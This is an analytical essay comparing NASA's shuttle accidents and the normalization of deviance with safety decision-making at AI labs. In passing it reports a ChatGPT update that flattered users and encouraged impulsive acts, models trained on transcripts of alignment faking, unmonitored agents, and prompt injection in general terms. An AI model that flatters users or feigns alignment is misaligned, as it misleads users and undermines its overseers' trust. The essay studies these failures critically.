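The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on two theories about dangerous technologies to explain the accident. It considered high-reliability theory "extremely useful in describing the culture that should exist" at NASA. It took a warning from normal accident theory, Perrow's argument that complex systems are bound to fail, that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause failures of their own. The board found neither theory "entirely appropriate" for understanding Columbia. It also worried that NASA would accept preventable risks if the agency came to see accidents as inevitable.

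NASA had assured the CAIB that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem," which on paper gave its engineers much the same right as a sailor on a carrier deck. But members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that people who raised doubts about a mission risked ridicule from their peers and managers.

The CAIB compared NASA with three organizations that it thought handled danger better:

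- Naval Reactors, which oversees the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its leaders ask for dissenting views, and when nobody dissents they are expected to examine the decision critically themselves. It had also taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people, while NASA had no comparable training based on its own accidents.
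- SUBSAFE, which the Navy started two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, sets safety requirements for submarines. Program managers cannot relax a requirement without approval from the separate organization that owns it.
- The Aerospace Corporation independently checks Air Force rockets before launch and reports in writing whether they are ready. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

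These comparisons are limited because the CAIB picked the organizations for their good records and, as it acknowledged, they differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission. The Aerospace figures are especially hard to interpret because the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways. Shuttles had been lost on two of 113 flights, or 1.8%, a lower rate than that of the rockets Aerospace had checked.

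However, the CAIB's main lesson from them does not depend on those statistics. A program manager has to worry about cost and schedule, so someone else should decide when to waive a safety requirement. The CAIB wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority, outside program management, that would be responsible for technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them.

NASA's safety staff did not have this independence, because the programs they oversaw paid for their work. One safety manager at Johnson represented the space center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at once, and was expected to review his own activities. During Columbia's flight, NASA's top safety official, Bryan O'Connor, heard about a possible request for pictures and left the decision to the shuttle managers.

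An independent authority might have helped most before the flight. The rule against shedding debris still existed, and if the authority had been responsible for it, each launch likely to break it would have needed the authority's approval. That would have put the burden of proof back on those who wanted to fly. The authority might still have approved the launch, since its engineers might have shared the general confidence about foam.

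### Parallels with Challenger

Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both the Rogers Commission and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), said that she heard "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia investigation, and the CAIB devoted a chapter to them. NASA had come to accept foam loss in the same way it had accepted O-ring erosion. In both cases, the decision to tolerate the first incident became the precedent for tolerating later ones. The CAIB compared NASA's engineering experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to take in each worse incident.

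NASA missed an unusually strong warning in the year or so before each accident. Before Challenger, it was the cold flight of January 1985, and before Columbia, it was the foam strike on Atlantis in October 2002. Engineers treated both as unlikely to recur, and managers then lowered the official status of both problems while shuttles kept flying.

Before Challenger, engineers had written a series of increasingly worried memos about the O-rings. The CAIB found nothing similar about foam before Columbia. Acceptance of the danger had apparently gone further in 2003 than in 1986, when Boisjoly and his colleagues had at least come to distrust their own earlier analysis.

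The chapter calls this process normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, reports that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter herself, so the CAIB's agreement with her theory does not independently confirm it. The facts about foam still support it, because she had published her account of Challenger seven years before Columbia was lost, and the same pattern turned up in a different part of the shuttle.

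### What NASA changed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had reason to doubt that reforms would last. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had called for an independent safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority. In 1990 congressional auditors found that safety staff at the space centers still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Over the following decade the shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA handed more of its safety work to contractors. The board concluded that the schedule pressure and silent safety program of 1986 had returned by the eve of Columbia's last flight.

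NASA responded to the CAIB's findings with *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence* (2004), which considered how they applied to the whole agency. It also began to teach from its own failures, publishing a case study of the foam strike based on the CAIB's report (NASA, 2013). The shuttle returned to flight in 2005 and flew 22 times through 2011 without another fatal accident. That record is encouraging, but it is too short to show that the underlying habits had changed. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights without a loss.

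More recent evidence comes from Starliner, a Boeing capsule that carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024. It lost some of its ability to maneuver as it approached the station, and the astronauts stayed in space for nine months. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation that blamed "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns" as well as hardware failures. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was one of "decision-making and leadership," Scientific American reported. Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that the investigators also faulted NASA's oversight of Boeing.

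Bloomberg's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) reported that NASA put the Starliner flight in the same category as Challenger and Columbia. The label exaggerates the resemblance, since nobody was hurt and NASA based the classification partly on financial losses. NASA also made a more cautious choice than in 2003. Engineers were still unsure about the capsule's thrusters, so the agency sent Starliner home empty and brought the astronauts back on another spacecraft.

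## What AI writers conclude about labs, and how well the comparison holds

AI writers draw two arguments from NASA's accidents, sometimes in the same paper. One is that a lab's managers will overrule staff who see a danger. The other is that the whole lab, including its safety staff, will come to accept the danger. Both could be true of the same lab, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

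*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which recommended HRO practices, did not separate the two. It cited Challenger partly to show that disasters can happen without competition, since the space race had largely faded by 1986. That understates the schedule pressure at NASA, and AI labs do compete.

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to a weakness called prompt injection. Language models cannot reliably tell their users' instructions from instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or e-mail. Rehberger argued that companies let these models take consequential actions anyway, and drop human checks over time because "it worked last time." Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quoted Rehberger's essay with approval and wondered whether anyone would care before an attack did serious economic harm. The example fits Vaughan's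 theory well because the flaw is public knowledge and can persist without anyone being overruled.

### How a lab could drift

Barkett and colleagues apply the theory to labs as a whole. They take four mechanisms from research on accidents and think labs show all of them:

- Production pressure: labs race one another, and the United States races China, so people who urge caution have to win the argument against people who urge speed.
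- False assurance from prior success: when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, staff treat that as evidence for both the model and the tests.
- Structural secrecy: safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, so a worrying result may never reach the people who decide on a release.
- Erosion of independent oversight: labs write, run and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing's employees did certification work on the 737 MAX for the aviation regulator.

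The evidence is uneven. Anyone can check that labs write their own safety policies. But Barkett and colleagues support their claim that the burden of proof has already shifted, as it did at NASA, by citing four works, mostly about AI races in general, three of which predate ChatGPT. They do not examine a particular release decision. They acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun," and that the departures of safety researchers and the repeated rewriting of safety policies would also fit a lab that was learning under difficult conditions.

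To address both arguments, they propose that labs record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them upward by a route that bypasses managers under pressure to ship. This rule would apply to messages like Rodney Rocha's unanswered e-mail about inspecting Columbia's wing. They also propose that the people who can halt a release be independent of those who can ship it, similar to the CAIB's independent technical authority.

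A rule about answering objections helps only if somebody objects, and Thiokol did not formally object in August 1985. A broader proposal from Barkett and colleagues would require separate evidence of safety for each new model, however well the last one had behaved, so somebody would have to make the case again even when nobody was worried. They also want outside evaluators who do not depend on labs for money or access, because a lab's own staff might approve that case without enough scrutiny.

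*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains why appointing an official critic often changes little. In experiments, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the group knew the dissent was a formality. A critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may only make a lab look careful.

Kroll and colleagues think what matters is whether an organization has agreed beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive. Their example is the "error budget" that large internet companies use. Managers decide in advance how much downtime a service may have, and when the service exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features. Managers can usually override the limit, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a formal review afterwards. Thiokol and NASA had no such agreement about cold joints, so Mulloy was free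 to object to a new rule on the eve of the launch.

An error budget works partly because outages cost companies money and anyone can measure them. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation or other outside pressure will have to enforce it. They also reject the idea of AI as a potential catastrophe in itself and write mainly about systems already in use, so they would probably not endorse every lesson that other AI writers draw from Challenger.

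### An overruled warning at OpenAI

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is an unusually well-documented case of a lab overruling its own specialists. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had changed how it trained GPT-4o, then the default model, partly by rewarding answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the reward that had kept the model from flattering people. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

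Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and so had its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company also asked experienced staff to talk with each new model, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI chose the good test results over the impressions of a few people and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after finishing the rollout, and later described the launch as "the wrong call."

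Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a clearer warning. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel about sycophancy. Users were also more likely to return daily to this version, a measure ChatGPT's managers watched closely. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection.

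OpenAI overruled a specific technical warning. Like Boisjoly with his photographs of black soot, the testers had a trained judgment but no numbers to support it. The cases differ in two large ways. No tester is on record as predicting serious harm, and OpenAI could reverse its update, which nobody can do with a shuttle launch.

OpenAI's next step looks more like shared acceptance. Having recognized that the model was sycophantic, the company went back to the version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. But the March version was better at math, science and coding than its predecessor, and the company did not want to lose those gains.

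Complaints from people who leave labs are usually less specific. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had lost out to "shiny products." His resignation is evidence of production pressure, but he was describing the company's priorities and did not identify another release like GPT-4o, which managers approved over a technical objection.

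### What labs did in 2026

In July 2026 employees of several labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of the letter's release has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

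The letter does not describe an overruled warning, because many of the people who would have overruled it signed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists signatories including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Leike, who had moved to Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

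It does not fit normalization of deviance very well either. Mulloy and Ham believed that their shuttles were safe enough to fly, whereas the signatories wrote that they saw "a real risk" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Giving experts more power or improving internal review would not remove the pressure on people who see a danger but keep going because their rivals will.

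METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They did not think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment. They disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning, but Anthropic did not overrule a warning of imminent danger. Still, an assurance that rests on models' limited ability will weaken with each stronger model, even if nothing has gone wrong so far.

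Two weeks later the reviewers and the company disagreed about a measurement. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk was low but that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted more than half of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

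These reviews show that outsiders can object and sometimes get an answer. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) said in May that it expected the company to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review altogether, though it did not, and it redacted nothing. But the kind of evaluator Barkett and colleagues want would not need the company's permission.

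Anthropic's own report also covers lapses that may be examples of normalization. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including training a model directly on misaligned behavior and running unmonitored AI agents that had access to sensitive resources. Another lapse, training on transcripts of models that pretend to share their developers' aims, is the closest to Vaughan's theory because it happened repeatedly. But Anthropic disclosed these lapses, and the list does not show that managers had dismissed a warning about them.

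In November, by contrast, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and calling it "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to alignment and related projects.

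So Anthropic's leaders made a real sacrifice without waiting for an accident, and there is no record of an overruled warning in this case. However, NASA had also postponed Challenger's launch because of crosswinds. An organization's willingness to wait when it recognizes a problem does not show how it treats a problem it has grown used to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related point about earlier slowdowns when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

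### Objections to the comparison

NASA's engineers could measure how deeply gas had eroded an O-ring, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI failures are harder to define and that staff often cannot tell a worrying anomaly from normal behavior. They argue that this makes matters worse, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. That is a good reason to worry about AI, but a weaker reason to expect normalization of deviance, which requires some expected performance to deviate from. Deviation was hard to establish even in the dispute over Anthropic's threshold, where METR had a written standard and unusual access but could say only that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

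The contrast with NASA is smaller than it first appears. In the decisions that mattered most, the shuttle engineers faced conditions far outside those they had measured, and they also had to rely on judgment.

Experts at labs also disagree with one another, so advice to "listen to the experts" leaves open which ones to follow. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that disagreement should itself count against proceeding. He says that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2–20% and others above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as the CAIB wanted. But officials can close a bridge, whereas a lab that stops work alone does not stop its rivals. A rule that let any one dissenter stop work would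 also stop nearly everything, so the advance agreements that Kroll and colleagues recommend seem more workable.

Another objection is that many lab leaders are scientists and can follow a technical warning. But Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, could follow one too, and he still approved Challenger's launch. Technical training makes a leader less likely to misunderstand a warning, but it does not remove the pressure to ship. It might even make it harder to notice that leaders and staff have both come to accept a risk, since they would have learned the same assumptions.

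Labs also discuss their risks far more openly than NASA did. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A senior shuttle manager probably would not have published something similar about the O-rings. Barkett and colleagues accept that people in AI safety are more self-aware than NASA was, but argue that awareness does not help while the organization's structure stays the same. They add that this is easier to assert than to verify. Challenger gives their argument some support, since NASA had formally acknowledged the O-ring problem and kept flying.

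The most serious difficulty is how researchers choose their cases. They start from disasters and look backward, so they find the warnings that came true. Commissions don't investigate overruled warnings that proved harmless. Six of the seven shuttle flights known to have lost foam from the bipod ramp returned safely, so an engineer who predicted disaster every time would have been wrong six times. The GPT-4o case has the same problem, because outsiders learned about the testers' doubts only after the update had failed in public.

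Barkett and colleagues say their cases illustrate how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. If the process is that common, finding it in a lab is weak evidence that the lab is heading for a disaster. Their remaining argument is that a large AI failure might be impossible to recover from, so even a small chance that an ignored warning is right would matter. That may well be true, but supporting it requires evidence about AI, which the shuttle accidents cannot provide.

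### Learning or normalization

A lab that rewrites its safety policy might be learning from experience or lowering its standards. To tell which, Barkett and colleagues suggest that researchers collect every version of the labs' safety policies and the safety documents they publish with new models, code each change as stricter or looser, and check whether the changes came after safety findings or after competitors' moves. If labs are learning, changes should follow new safety information and tend to clarify or strengthen the thresholds. If they are normalizing danger, changes should follow competitors' moves, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a lab adjust to its rivals should become entrenched.

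Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has material for studying how a lab changes its thresholds. It includes sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. An update could reflect new knowledge or competitive pressure. To tell which, a researcher would need to know which way the threshold moved, what Anthropic had recently learned and what its competitors had just released.

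The test can also be applied to OpenAI. After a safety failure led it to withdraw the GPT-4o update, the company promised a stricter rule. It would block launches based on testers' judgment, even when A/B tests looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that they faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If OpenAI had loosened its new rule soon after that message, the change would count as normalization under the test.

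The dates will often be ambiguous, because a rival's new model is a competitive event but can also be safety information if it reveals a new ability. There are only a few labs, each with a handful of policy revisions, so a pattern could easily arise by chance.

The O-rings show a deeper problem with the test. Thiokol accepted erosion in 1984 after new safety information came in, so by timing alone the decision would have looked like learning. The only hint of normalization would have been that Thiokol was tolerating more damage, but engineers sometimes have good reason to relax a limit that was too strict. To tell learning from normalization, a reviewer in 1984 would have had to check whether Thiokol's calculation of the maximum erosion was sound.
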